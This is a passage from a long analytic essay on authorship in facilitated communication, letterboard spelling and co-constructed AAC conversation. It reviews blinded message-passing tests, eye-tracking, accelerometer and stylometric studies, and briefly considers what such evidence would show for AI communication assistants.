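Another test removed the facilitator's view of the letters. Pupils were asked to type their own names while the facilitator, who knew the name, kept their eyes closed. Every result was nonsense. One boy who could write his name with a pen typed "gåujy", which contained none of the five letters in his name. The researcher then quietly turned the board over to its blank side. Two pupils turned it back, but the others kept tapping the blank surface, guided by a facilitator who did not know the letters were gone.

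Three correct answers out of 190 need explanation. One was "pocketknife", an object the facilitator had seen earlier in the testing. The same pair had just typed that word when the pupil was looking at a ball. Another pupil read "a boy eats" and typed "boy boy yes drives". The third pupil read "watch", typed "end of writing", and then typed "watch" when the researcher asked him to continue. This is the most impressive of the three, but neither of the pupils who succeeded at reading could point to a single letter on request without help. Saloviita and colleagues think the common words may have come up by accident, or a facilitator may have briefly opened their eyes.

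The two children who could already write single words did worse with facilitation. Shown a picture of a teddy eating honey, a ten-year-old girl typed "teddy eats honey" without a facilitator, using all ten fingers. With a facilitator, she typed strings like "ollo illoillo oppi".

The study had weaknesses. Facilitators closed their eyes instead of wearing patches, so they could have peeked, but peeking would have raised the number of correct blinded answers and so cannot explain why there were so few. Nobody formally checked whether the therapist followed the procedure in every session, and three pupils completed only part of the study. The scorers knew which condition each answer came from, but someone who did not know rescored 26% of the answers and agreed on 99% of them.

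The number of trials also limits what the test can show about an individual pupil. Three pupils each failed all 25 trials in which no facilitator both knew the answer and could see the board. If the trials were independent, someone who could get a message through half the time would fail all 25 about once in 33 million tests. Someone who succeeded one time in ten would fail all 25 about 7% of the time. The test therefore rules out that these three pupils could communicate reliably enough for conversation, but not that they could occasionally get a message through.

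### What the reviews found

Most other controlled tests gave similar results. Hirshoren and Gregory (1995) tested 22 people and, according to *Controlled Studies*, found only 2 of 192 responses that might have come from the users. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) gave 21 autistic people 20 hours of training in FC and then tested them with facilitators who could neither see nor hear the questions. Some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training, but none appeared in the test.

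Schlosser and colleagues gathered this evidence for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication in *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014). They separated studies that tested authorship from studies that analysed typed messages without establishing who wrote them. They concluded from the experimental evidence that facilitators write the messages and that FC has no validity.

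Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018) repeated the search in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, while ASHA, the American speech-language association, was updating its position statement. They found 18 relevant papers, none of which reported a new test of authorship. Three analysed interviews with FC users without first checking who was answering, and the other 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. Because critical papers can accumulate without any new experiment, the number of papers against FC is not itself a measure of the evidence.

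Nobody has produced adequate evidence that the Rapid Prompting Method, a letterboard method, works, whereas FC has failed many tests that could have shown it working. In *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019) looked for studies capable of demonstrating the Rapid Prompting Method's effects and found none, a result researchers call an empty review.

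Seven years later, *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) again found no study that met its criteria. The reviewers had found 5,856 publications mentioning these methods or their variants, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026). The review is dated 17 July 2026 and two citation databases already index it, but Drexel University's research catalogue still lists it as forthcoming in the *Review Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders*.

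Supporters of letterboard methods dispute what the empty result means. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, told The Transmitter that the criteria were too narrow because they excluded eye tracking and analyses of movement and style, which are a different kind of evidence from message passing. The newsletter Thinking Person's Guide to Autism ridiculed calling a review with no studies an analysis. Schlosser replies in *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* that caution is still warranted because a closely related method has failed and attributing words to the wrong person can do serious harm.

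Letterboard methods resemble FC, which is a good reason to suspect that helpers influence the spelling. Helpers know what answer they expect, they can see the letters, and Kezuka's observations suggest how they might give cues without touching the speller. But the resemblance doesn't show how much influence they have. The reviews also share several authors, including Schlosser and Hemsley, so they are not independent of each other, whereas the experiments on FC came from many separate groups.

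The *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* was due to publish a message-passing study of these methods in 2018. The researchers had planned to recruit several participants, but the paper became a case study of a mother who facilitated for her minimally verbal son. According to The Transmitter, she had told people in her community that she was taking part, and she withdrew her consent because she believed the case study would identify her. The abstract, which is still on a preprint server, reports blinded and unblinded tests and no evidence of authentic communication. The result comes from one pair, and there is no published paper for others to examine.

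David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks facilitated methods may benefit some autistic people, particularly those who go on to spell independently. But he told The Transmitter that message passing was a reasonable test if researchers tried it with enough people to see whether it worked for some and not for others. If most people in a small group were not genuine spellers, the group's average could hide one who was.

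### Objections to the tests

Advocates say people fail the tests because being tested makes them anxious. (Some also call the tests unethical, which is a separate question from whether the results are sound.) Testing may well be stressful for someone who has spent years hearing that they understand nothing. But that anxiety should affect open trials too, and the Finnish pairs named 63 of 72 objects correctly when the facilitator could see them.

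Anxiety could explain the results only if it arose just when the facilitator lacked the answer. This could happen in plain blinded trials if the facilitator became tense and the user felt it through their hand. Anxiety is a poor explanation for the results of false-cue trials, where the facilitator had a word in mind and no reason to be nervous.

Saloviita and colleagues also changed the setting to make anxiety less likely. The school's speech therapist, who knew the pupils, ran the tests in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, mostly in the usual therapy room. The school chose the assistants it considered most successful with FC, and the researchers used no screens or headphones. They stopped whenever a pupil or an assistant seemed uncomfortable. Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) also worked in natural settings with familiar pairs, varied the form of the answers, and ended a session if the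 user seemed anxious. *Controlled Studies* reports no valid communication from any of their seven users.

Douglas Biklen, who brought FC to the United States, suggested that users might recognize a picture but be unable to produce its exact name on demand. A test that accepted only "cup" could therefore be unfair to someone who typed "drink". To allow for this, Saloviita and colleagues accepted approximate spellings and related words, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife. In the description task, the pupils could give any answer that fitted the picture, but none of the 35 answers was correct.

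Other researchers dropped naming tasks. Moore, Donovan and Hudson (1993) had five users take part in activities and then discuss them with a facilitator who had not been there. None of the users conveyed what they had done. Vazquez (1995) used a game to test the word-finding explanation with three users over five months. *Controlled Studies* mentions a user who saw a banana and typed "little green garbage truck". Someone who cannot find the word "banana" might call it yellow, call it a fruit, or give up, but would not usually give a fluent description of something else.

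In the Finnish study, eight of ten pupils pointed correctly to all ten pictures in a series without help, but only two could point to letters and numbers. Most of the other eight could evidently point, so they probably did not know the letters. This counts against Biklen's proposal that some users cannot type alone because they have developmental dyspraxia, a difficulty in starting or stopping voluntary movements.

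Edelson, Rimland and colleagues (1998) replaced the facilitator's hand with a mechanical support. All six users had scored above chance with a human facilitator, but none could type with the device. A machine may support an arm less well than a person does, so this result alone would not establish who wrote the messages. It is consistent with the message-passing tests, in which the same facilitator gave the same support in every trial and only the facilitator's knowledge changed.

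### Reported successes

Some controlled studies reported that users passed. *Controlled Studies* lists two possible successes among eight users in one experiment, two among seven in another, and three among 18 in a conference paper, and marks all of them as questionable. The website is written by firm opponents of FC, so its summaries are a poor source for the best case in favour.

*Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation* (Olney, 2001) gives a fuller account of the positive evidence. It cites a study by Cardinal and colleagues (1996) in which users practised typing words they had been shown while the facilitator was absent. Some succeeded, and they improved with practice. This suggests that a single test on an unfamiliar task could underestimate a user, although the improvement might also come from leaked information or from guesses that get easier with repetition.

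Olney's own experiment gave nine users plenty of practice. They played a computer vocabulary game in which they chose A, B, C or D to match a word to one of four definitions. For blinded trials, Olney turned the monitor so the user could see it but the facilitator could not. Users agreed to each blinded game and could stop at any time. Four of the nine scored above chance in at least one blinded game.

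In the scored blinded games, the four users chose the right definition 66 times out of 127, or 52%, which is too often to dismiss as luck because guessing would give about 25%. They then played ten items each without a facilitator's support and got 9 of the 40 right, about what guessing would give. The users may have known the answers and needed support to select them, as defenders could argue, or the answers may have reached the facilitator in some other way.

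Olney could see the screen and sat close to both the user and the facilitator, and acknowledged that unintended cues were unlikely but not impossible. A tester who could not see the screen would have removed that possibility. The experiment also had no false-cue condition, so it could not show how much the facilitators contributed. Users could stop whenever they wanted, and this may have affected which games reached the ten items that Olney required before scoring them. Choosing a definition is evidence that someone can read, which is different from being able to compose a paragraph. Olney described the evidence as limited.

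Retesting the four users with those changes would have been informative. Simon, Whitehair and Toll (1996) did retest one user from their earlier study, which had reported possible successes. In the retest, nothing the user typed through FC conveyed information the facilitator lacked. *Controlled Studies* reports that the same user was 100% accurate with the Picture Exchange Communication System, in which a person communicates by handing over pictures.

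### What a failed test does not show

The retest is a reason not to treat FC results as measurements of intelligence or understanding. The user knew what had happened and reported it every time by handing over pictures, but the information did not get through when a facilitator held the user's arm. It would have been wrong to conclude from the failed FC trials that this person had nothing to say.

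Several Finnish pupils also knew more than they conveyed through FC. The girl who typed nonsense with a facilitator could name the pictures aloud and write the words herself. An eight-year-old who refused facilitation answered all the picture tasks correctly in speech. Most of the pupils who could neither read nor speak could still point to the right picture when the researcher named it.

A failed blinded test applies only to messages that a particular user and facilitator produce by a particular method. It is strong evidence against relying on those messages if the pair succeed in the open condition, fail repeatedly in the blinded one, and type answers that match false cues given to the facilitator. It cannot establish what the user thinks, what they might learn to read, or whether they would do better with another aid. If the user also fails the open trials, the result shows even less,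 because the task may have been too hard.

The test also provides little evidence about communication other than typing. Four of the Finnish pupils sometimes resisted facilitation by pushing, spitting or kicking, both in ordinary lessons and in the test. Saloviita and colleagues could not measure whether these pupils were rejecting the method or were just tired. When the researchers reported their results, the special school stopped using FC, but the other school continued using it.

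## Gaze, movement and writing style as evidence of authorship

Some researchers think blinded tests are unfair to people who cannot speak, and have looked for signs of authorship in ordinary typing sessions instead. They have measured where users look, whose finger moves first, and whether users' texts differ from one another in style.

### Looking at a letter before pointing to it

*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) reports a study of nine autistic people, aged 14 to 26, who spelled on a letterboard. None could answer an open-ended question in speech. A centre that teaches the method had picked them as skilled users, and each had at least two years' practice. They wore glasses with one camera facing the eye and another facing forwards, so the researchers could work out, frame by frame, which letter each person looked at and which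 they touched.

The same helper worked with all nine spellers. She read aloud a text about either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, paused after each part to ask questions, and held the board upright in front of the spellers without touching them. The 24 questions ranged from simple ones, such as "Spell 'decade'", to open ones, such as whether the speller could think of something they had to wait for. One young man's answer included "I feel like world is waiting on me not the other way around".

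The spellers touched about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were right for the word they were spelling. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, with individuals ranging from 32% to 99%, and typically looked about half a second ahead. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Jaswal and colleagues randomly sampled each person's own recorded glances 1,000 times. All nine people looked ahead more often than in the random samples.

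The argument against cueing depends on speed. The first or second item the spellers looked at was the correct letter 60% of the time. If a helper were dictating "sunflower", the helper would have to signal S, and the speller would have to notice the signal, work out which of 26 letters it meant, and point, and they would have to repeat this for every letter after it. That ought to be slow and full of mistakes, with the speller looking at several wrong letters along the way. The spellers also paused before starting a new word, and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, so N to T was quicker than T to N. People without autism show similar patterns when they type.

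These results make it unlikely that the spellers were just holding out a finger while the helper moved the board beneath it. But a speller who was following cues, or guessing how a half-finished word would end, would also do better than random looking. The argument from speed also holds only if every letter needs its own cue. Someone who can spell "sunflower" needs no help to find the O after S, U, N, F and L. If an early cue settled the word, the speller could finish it quickly, looking at each letter before pointing to it.

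People look ahead in this way on a Ouija board, where two users rest their hands on a pointer that slides between letters, and many believe that a spirit is moving it. Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, fitted eye trackers to 40 people at a Ouija conference. The pairs sometimes spelled "Baltimore" on purpose, as instructed, and sometimes consulted the board as usual. When a consultation produced a meaningful answer, each person was 21% less likely to look at the next letter in advance than when spelling on purpose. However, at least one member of the pair looked ahead about as often as a single person did when spelling on purpose. Looking ahead also became roughly 5% more likely with each letter of the answer. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the first letters are close to random, and that the users' predictions take over as fewer words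 remain possible.

The comparison with letterboards is inexact, because the Ouija users produced the words together and neither was helping the other to communicate. The lower rate for individuals also suggests that gaze gives some indication of whether a person is spelling deliberately. But the experiment shows that people can look at a letter before the pointer reaches it even when nobody has chosen the word in advance. On a letterboard, the most informative glances would therefore be at the first letter of an answer, because a speller cannot predict it from earlier letters.

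The study did not exclude cues from the person holding the board. She knew the text, asked the questions and could see the letters. Depending on the text, 13 or 14 of the 24 questions had a single right answer, which she knew. Six of the nine spellers never looked at her while spelling, so they cannot have been reading her face, but they were all looking at the board she held.

In *Of Eye Movements and Autism*, Vyse points out that the assistant also did more than the paper's description of its methods suggests. In most of the published video clips, she called out each letter as the speller touched it and each word once it was complete, so the speller may have paused between words to listen to her. Vyse attributes the fast letter pairs to practice, since anyone who had spelled common words on such a board for three years would get quicker at going from N to T, whoever chose the words. In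 several clips, he could not tell whether the finger moved to the board or the board moved to the finger. The researchers counted a touch whenever the board bent, which would happen in either case. They released clips of only three spellers, so outsiders cannot check the other sessions.

Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that the helper sometimes redirected spellers or said a word before they had finished it. They compare this to ordinary conversation, in which people often complete each other's sentences. But a speller has to use a board that the helper is holding to reject a wrong completion.

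Advocates of facilitated methods treat the study as scientific vindication, according to The Transmitter, although it avoided message passing. It did so partly because an unfamiliar setting might make the spellers anxious. Katharine Beals, who teaches in Drexel University's autism programme, asked why eye-tracking headgear would not make them anxious too. Jaswal and colleagues also argue that nonspeaking children lack the years of practice speaking children get at telling people things they do not already know, and that letterboard lessons concentrate on material the helper knows. This might explain a poor result on a first attempt, but it is hard to reconcile with the open-ended answers, because a person who can tell the helper what they have had to wait for is already reporting something the helper does not know.

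Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* accepts that a helper could influence a speller, but calls the results an "existence proof" that some people can convey their own thoughts on a letterboard. It adds that all the participants were working towards spelling with nobody holding the board. Anyone who achieved this would provide much better evidence that their messages from then on were their own, but not that their earlier ones were. The dispute was still going on in 2026, when Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues argued for further research in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, and Beals, Hemsley and colleagues objected in *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*. The first group replied in *Independent typers exist*.

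Researchers can test spelling ability separately, without asking anyone to compose a message. In *Literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell (2024) had 31 autistic adolescents and adults tap targets on an iPad as each one pulsed, to find out whether they had learned English spelling conventions. A person needs that knowledge to write messages by spelling, but the game determined the targets, so participants had no chance to say anything of their own.

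### Whose finger moves first

Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, examined the movements of a 17-year-old boy and his facilitator for signs of who wrote the messages. The boy was deaf and autistic, with a moderate developmental delay. By himself he could type about 50 familiar words, such as the names of relatives, cartoon characters and makes of car, but no sentences. He did type sentences with the facilitator, a teacher who had used facilitated communication with him for three years.

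The teacher and the boy each wore an accelerometer, a small sensor that registers changes in speed, on one index finger. The boy typed with the teacher supporting his hand, his forearm (by holding his sleeve) or his elbow, and he also typed alone. For each key press, the researchers noted whose finger accelerated first.

| Support | Length of sample | Keys per minute | Boy's finger moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
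| Hand | 63 seconds | About 33 | 83% |
| Forearm | 57 seconds | About 26 | 68% |
| Elbow | 80 seconds | About 15 | 55% |
| None | 38 seconds | About 40 | Not applicable |

In most of the remaining forearm and elbow cases, the sensor detected no movement of the teacher's finger, so the falling percentages do not mean that she led more often as she moved up the arm. Faure and colleagues concluded that the boy was at least a co-author under all three kinds of support.

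But the sensors recorded when a finger sped up, and we can't tell from the order of movements who chose the letter. A facilitator might give way when the user's hand moves towards the letter she expects and resist when it moves elsewhere. The user would then move first every time, but the facilitator would be choosing the letters without knowing it.

Under hand support, the teacher's hand lay on the boy's, finger over finger, and their movements were only about 14 milliseconds apart on average. Faure and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their contributions very hard to separate. With elbow support, she could have steered his arm while her own finger stayed still. The researchers accept that small movements of the arm muscles might have had an influence, and suggest measuring muscle activity in future.

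The procedure did not control what the teacher knew. She asked the questions herself, in speech, sign language or writing, and Faure and colleagues describe no condition in which the boy had information that she lacked. The samples total just under four minutes, and the researchers selected them from two of the sessions because they considered them typical.

Faure and colleagues think the support made up for the boy's difficulties with movement. However, he typed fastest, and without errors, when nobody was holding him. They point out that he was used to typing those few words, so he may still have needed physical help with new ones. But the biggest change with support was that he went from typing single names to typing sentences, and a sensor on a finger cannot show where those sentences came from.

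They also mention an earlier study of this boy and five autistic adults, in which the users spent far less time looking at the screen or keyboard than he did in the new experiment. It is hard to pick out letters with one finger without seeing them, so a user who looks elsewhere is probably not choosing the letters, though watching the keyboard doesn't prove that a user is choosing them.

### Whether users have their own style

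In *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023), Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues compared writing habits in texts that two Italian FC centres had collected over two decades. At one centre, seven users produced 84,001 words with the same facilitator. At the other, ten users produced 481,228 words with several facilitators. None of the users could write independently. The researchers reasoned that if the facilitators had written everything, only the facilitators' own styles should be detectable.

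The comparison begins with the 1,000 most frequent words in the whole collection. For each word *w* and text *A*, the software works out how far the word's frequency in that text lies above or below its average across all the texts, measured in standard deviations. Call this score *z*(*w*, *A*). A text is then a list of 1,000 scores, and the distance between texts *A* and *B* is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − Σ *z*(*w*, *A*) *z*(*w*, *B*) / √[Σ *z*(*w*, *A*)² × Σ *z*(*w*, *B*)²]

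where each sum runs over all the words. The distance is 0 if the two texts depart from the average in the same pattern, 1 if their patterns are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose there were only two words, "but" and "very". A text with scores of +1 and −1 would be at distance 0 from one with +2 and −2, because both favour "but" over "very", and at distance 2 from one with −1 and +1. Writers pay little attention to how often they use common words, which is why researchers use such counts to identify the authors of disputed texts.

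In the first experiment, Nicoli and colleagues studied users who had all written with the same facilitator. They divided each user's text into two halves and checked which halves were closest to each other. They tried three ways of dividing the texts, then repeated the comparison using sequences of three characters instead of words. Halves by the same user paired up, with one exception.

The second experiment compared 28 sets of texts, each from one user working with one facilitator. The sets grouped mainly by facilitator. If facilitators were the only influence on style, each set should have been closer to every other set from the same facilitator than to any set from a different one. But in 27 of 60 comparisons, a set from the same user with a different facilitator was closer than at least one set from the same facilitator. The average distance was 0.89 both for sets that shared only a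 user and for sets that shared only a facilitator, compared with 1.10 for sets that shared neither.

The facilitators' influence extended to the spelling of "yes". The same users typed the correct Italian "sì" with one facilitator and "si" with another. Nicoli and colleagues could not tell whether the difference arose during typing or because someone corrected the files afterwards.

They rightly warn that style cannot show whether the thoughts in a text are the user's or the facilitator's, but they go beyond what style can show when they conclude that facilitated communication extends users' ability to express themselves.

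Nicoli and colleagues' results might not even show that the users influenced the style. *Facilitated messages attributed to different people show distinctive styles*, an essay on a website run by critics of FC, proposes that facilitators unknowingly imagine a personality for each client and write in its voice, as novelists do for their characters. Nicoli and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They reply that research on imitating style concerns deliberate imitation, whereas critics say facilitators influence the typing unconsciously. They also ask what a facilitator could be imitating, since the user has no independent writing to copy. Finally, they argue that if a second facilitator copied the texts from the first, the copy should include the first facilitator's habits as well as the user's.

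The first two replies are weak. People can talk differently to a toddler and a bank manager without planning to, and a novelist can invent a character without basing it on a real person. The third is stronger, because the second experiment did find traces of the same user across facilitators. But a new facilitator who knew the client, and perhaps had read the earlier texts, might pick up the client's supposed manner while keeping many of their own writing habits. Subject matter could also have contributed to these traces. A list of 1,000 words includes topic words as well as common ones like "and" and "the", so a user whose sessions were often about swimming would have a recognizable vocabulary even if the facilitator wrote every sentence.

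The same essay suggests how users might affect the style without supplying any content. If a user hits an unexpected letter, the facilitator may unconsciously steer towards a word that fits it. The Italian texts are full of rare and invented words, such as "tristeggiare", a verb formed from the word for "sad". If some of these words arose this way, the user helped determine them by hitting a particular letter, without meaning anything by it.

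### Taking part without supplying the content

All of these measures can provide evidence that something about the user affected the typing, but a message expresses the user's intent only if it also changes with what the user means. In the Finnish false-cue trials, one pair typed a sentence about a bus stop that only the facilitator had seen. Nobody tracked the pupil's eyes, but even if a tracker had shown him looking at B, U and S before he touched them, the sentence would still have been the facilitator's.

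Gaze and movement would be more useful as evidence if researchers recorded them during blinded tests. Looking ahead would not be evidence of authorship if spellers did it just as reliably when typing a word that only the helper had seen. But if they did it only for words they had seen themselves, researchers would have a reason to trust the same pattern in everyday conversations, where blinding the helper is rarely practical.

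None of these studies involved AI software, so applying them to an AI assistant requires some inference. The question Faure and colleagues studied, who physically made the movement, is much easier to answer for a communication aid. For Friday's invitation, the aid's log might record that it displayed "Yes, I'd love to!" and that the user's switch closed two seconds later. If nobody was touching the user or the switch, there is no doubt that the user pressed it, but the log would not show whether the user meant the reply.

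Gaze records would not help much on an aid that the user operates by eye. The user selects an item by looking at it, so the records will show a look before every selection, including mistaken ones. A log is better evidence when it contains something the assistant could not easily have supplied. If the user typed "home by 9" before any suggestion appeared, at least that condition probably came from them.

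Writing style is weaker evidence of authorship with software than with facilitators. Nicoli and colleagues could ask where a facilitator would find a style to imitate, but an assistant trained on a user's past messages, like the one Weinberg used, already has one. It could answer the friend with the user's favourite phrases and usual joke before the user had done anything. Both the friend and anyone comparing styles would probably attribute the reply to the user. An unfamiliar style would not prove much either, since a user who types "tell landlord heating broken" may want the message written in a different style from their own.

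## Messages built jointly with a conversation partner

In many conversations with a communication aid, the partner openly supplies most of the words, and the user expects this. Smith's *Accessing the Voices of Children who use Augmentative and Alternative Communication* describes Sander, a boy of nearly six who communicated with a book of just under 300 graphic symbols. He told his teacher about his day by pointing to the symbols for "talk", "unit" and "lotto". After each symbol, the teacher turned it into a full question, such as whether he had played lotto, and Sander confirmed with mouth movements that the teacher could read. When the teacher asked who he had played with, he pointed to "kitchen". The teacher asked if he had played in the kitchen, but he signalled no and looked at the kitchen door. The teacher then asked whether he had played with Mari, who worked there, and he signalled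 yes.

Sander had no symbol for Mari and never produced a sentence, but the teacher found out who he had played with. Researchers call this co-construction, in which the user and partner build a message or its meaning together, turn by turn.

### Hints, guesses and repairs

In co-construction, the user of a communication aid may transmit only a clue. The partner guesses what it means, expands it or repeats it back, and the user confirms the result, rejects it or repairs it with another clue. The clues can be looks, gestures and sounds as well as words from the device. Griffiths and colleagues say that designers of communication aids often treat the device as the only channel that matters because they work from an older model of communication, in which a sender puts a complete thought into words and transmits them, and a receiver decodes the words to recover the thought.

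Auer and Hörmeyer (2015), in *Achieving intersubjectivity in Augmented and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, studied three young people with severe cerebral palsy whose devices could all produce full sentences. One of them, Regina, operated hers by knocking her head left or right against switches in her wheelchair's headrest. Composing a whole sentence took so long that the three communicated with their bodies wherever they could and used their devices mainly for single words. Their speaking partners had to infer the rest and often did the larger share of the work.

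One word can need a lot of interpretation. Sander chose "gun" to say that a boat trip had felt dangerous, because he had no symbol for that. Smith also describes a girl who had just watched a video of a mother jumping into a swimming pool. She opened the conversation with a sentence stored in her device, "I've made my first communion", and her own mother guessed that it related to a time they went swimming. Children who depend on this kind of shared knowledge can talk easily only to people who know them well.

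The method also depends on the user's "yes" and "no". *Sensitivity to Communication Partners During Naturalistic AAC Conversations in Cantonese Chinese* reviews earlier research in which AAC users confirmed, denied and gave information more often than they did anything else in conversation. Auer and Hörmeyer note that people with severe cerebral palsy can usually nod and shake their heads, but that a partner may need practice to tell a deliberate movement from an involuntary one.

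The device can make this harder. *The role of the body in SGD-mediated interactions* (Benson-Goldberg, Gullion and Erickson, 2025) analysed conversations between a young man and a familiar partner, with and without his speech-generating device. He needed his body to communicate in both cases, and had to work harder to communicate with it when attention was on the device. A partner watching the screen may also miss a refusal in the user's face.

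### A story from a photograph

Solomon-Rice and Soto (2010), in *Co-construction as a facilitative factor in supporting the personal narratives of children*, studied what adults do when a child tells a personal story through a communication aid. The adults asked questions, prompted with phrases like "tell me more", and repeated the child's words as a question. For example, when one child said "mama make my hair", the adult replied "mama make your hair?" so that the child could correct any mistake.

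This study includes the conversation about a photograph in which a child told a therapist "nervous", "me" and "Mom". The therapist began by asking how the child had felt that day, but did not suggest any particular feeling. The child chose "nervous" and could have picked another word if the device had one.

The therapist then asked who the story was about and pointed to the device, showing the child how to answer without suggesting what to say. The child selected "me". The therapist repeated the word and wrote it on a large sheet of paper, which gave the child a chance to object. Finally, the therapist asked if there was anybody else, pointed to a person in the photograph and asked who it was. The child selected "Mom", which was less of a contribution than "nervous" because the therapist had already picked out the person and may have known who she was.

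The therapist asked all the questions and the child answered them. The child could fairly easily have given a different answer, but refusing a question would have been harder. To talk about the cake, the child would have had to ignore the therapist and find "cake" on the device.

### Ordering breakfast with three words

Goodwin (1995), in *Co-Constructing Meaning in Conversations With an Aphasic Man*, studied a more extreme case. The man, whom this paper calls Rob, is Chil, who responded to the bird photographs with little more than "yes". He had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, but understood what people said to him.

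At breakfast, a nurse asked if he would like toast. He said "yes", then "no", and rocked his hand from side to side. He wanted an English muffin, which is close enough to toast that a plain "no" might have led the nurse to ask about eggs or cereal. She did not work this out and asked about toppings. He refused cheese and then butter, but he later chose butter, so he was probably objecting to the whole subject of toppings. He said "no" again while the nurse was still thinking of another topping to offer.

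His wife tried "Just jelly?" He gave a short "no" and looked past both women in obvious frustration. The nurse started towards the refrigerator to show him what was in it, and his wife asked, "English muffin?" He jerked his head back towards her and said "yes" as if asking to hear it again. When she repeated the question, his "yes" was louder and longer, and rose sharply in pitch.

| Part of the order | Who put it into words | Chil's response |
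|---|---|---|
| Toast | Nurse | "Yes", then "no", with a gesture |
| A topping for the toast | Nurse, then wife | Refused every suggestion, and once refused before hearing one |
| An English muffin | Wife | Confirmed, and confirmed again when the nurse held up the packet |
| Only one muffin | Wife | None recorded |
| Jelly on the muffin | Nurse | Refused |
| Butter on the muffin | Wife and nurse | Confirmed |

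Chil did not name any food, but the evidence that he chose the muffin and the butter is strong. He turned down the wrong suggestions and kept objecting until the two women dropped the wrong question. The evidence that he chose the number of muffins is weaker. His wife said "Just one", nobody asked him about it, and the nurse went straight on to jelly. If he had said "no" at that point, it would have sounded like an answer about the jelly.

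Goodwin observes that everyone in these exchanges assumes there is a right answer, and that Chil knows it and is entitled to say whether a guess is correct. His family compared the process, which could take a very long time, to the game Twenty Questions. During one telephone call, Chil, his wife and the nurse could not get Chil's message across to his son. They left it unfinished rather than settle for something plausible, and the nurse rang the son again that evening when, after several hours, they had worked it out.

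### When the partner's guess becomes the answer

Partners do not always wait for a clear answer. For *Common ground in AAC*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) filmed three seven-year-old girls who used AAC in a British special school, collecting 10.5 hours of video over 14 weeks. In one recording, a staff member called Sally was making an omelette with a girl called Maya and asked if she wanted salt in it. Maya looked between the bowl and her device's screen, closed her eyes, and looked at the bowl and the screen again. She may have been about to use the device, or to decline. Sally asked, "yes? no?", and then decided for her, saying "you do".

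Maya later commented that the omelette was salty. This does not prove that she had tried to refuse salt, since she could have asked for it and then found there was too much. But Sally had interpreted ambiguous movements as a "yes", and Maya had no quick way to correct her.

The other two girls had more success because their actions were harder to ignore. Grace raised both arms and called out, and her teacher turned to face her. Clara dropped marker pens on the floor one by one, waiting each time until a teaching assistant was looking. A child who can make only small movements has less chance of interrupting an adult's guess. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that even researchers who can replay the video have difficulty deciding which movements are deliberate.

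A clear "yes" can also mislead. Smith suggests that a child may accept an inaccurate interpretation because trying again takes too much effort, because the adult's version is more interesting and keeps an enjoyable conversation going, or because the child is used to complying with adults.

Sometimes the partner adds a detail and nobody notices whether the child agreed to it. A boy called J watched a video while his teaching assistant was out of the room, and afterwards told her about it with the words "bad", "boy", "yellow" and "down". When she questioned him, he confirmed that something was yellow and that the bad boy had made somebody fall. She then asked, "on a banana?" Smith counts the banana as part of the story the two of them built, but the published transcript ends with the question. The teaching assistant had not seen the video, so the boy and the fall must have come from J, but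 the banana may have been only a good guess.

### If all meaning is joint, does authorship matter?

Griffiths and colleagues report that people who work on co-construction in AAC consider the question of specific authorship less important. This view can be extended into a three-step argument that authorship hardly matters at all.

1. People always build meaning together in conversation, whether or not one of them has a disability.
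2. If they built a meaning together, it does not belong to any one of them.
3. If it does not belong to any one of them, there is no point in asking who authored the message.

There is good evidence that conversation is a joint activity. *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication* describes how speakers and listeners constantly signal to each other that they have understood, and cites a comparison of 12 languages in which people stopped to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. But people also come to a conversation with things already in mind. Auer and Hörmeyer, who stress the joint side of communication, reject the idea that it could work without anything stored in individual minds, because people have to learn even single words. Chil rejected several suggestions before anybody mentioned a muffin, so he evidently had something in mind that the others had not yet guessed.

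The argument that jointly created meaning therefore belongs to nobody is weaker. Auer and Hörmeyer endorse a remark by Fuchs and De Jaegher that co-created meaning is "not necessarily attributable" to either partner, which still allows for many cases where at least part of it is attributable. In Chil's breakfast order, one can list who raised each item and how Chil responded. J's story is harder to divide, because he supplied "boy" and "down" and the assistant supplied the idea that the boy had made somebody else fall. But one can still identify which words came from J and which ideas he only confirmed.

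It matters who authored a jointly built message when something depends on the answer, so the claim that there is no point in asking is wrong in those cases. If Maya did not want salt, the "yes" that she and Sally created together did not express what she wanted. When a message typed through facilitated communication accused a parent of abuse, a court had to know whether the accusation came from the child or the facilitator.

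*A Competent Speaker Who Can't Speak* (Goodwin, 2004) provides evidence for a better argument. Theories of language usually define a speaker as someone who can produce sentences alone, and by that standard Chil is not a speaker. Yet he could tell a complex story by leading other people to say the words he needed and then claiming those words as his own. Testing him without his family would have shown his disability but missed most of what he could do. On this view, authorship is a position that people take in a conversation with the others' cooperation. Requiring disabled people to author their messages alone holds them to a standard that nobody else has to meet.

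This is a persuasive objection to requiring users to find their own words. Chil ordered his breakfast, and any account of authorship that denies it is wrong. But his claim to the order depended on everyone knowing who had made which guesses. The nurse asked him to confirm "English muffin" because she had heard his wife say it. If she had believed the words came from Chil, she would have had nothing to confirm. Pease and Griffiths argue more generally that interaction relies on a shared understanding that each participant is the author of their own contributions. People can build a message together only if they keep track of who added what, because otherwise they do not know what still needs checking.

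### Telling joint construction from substitution

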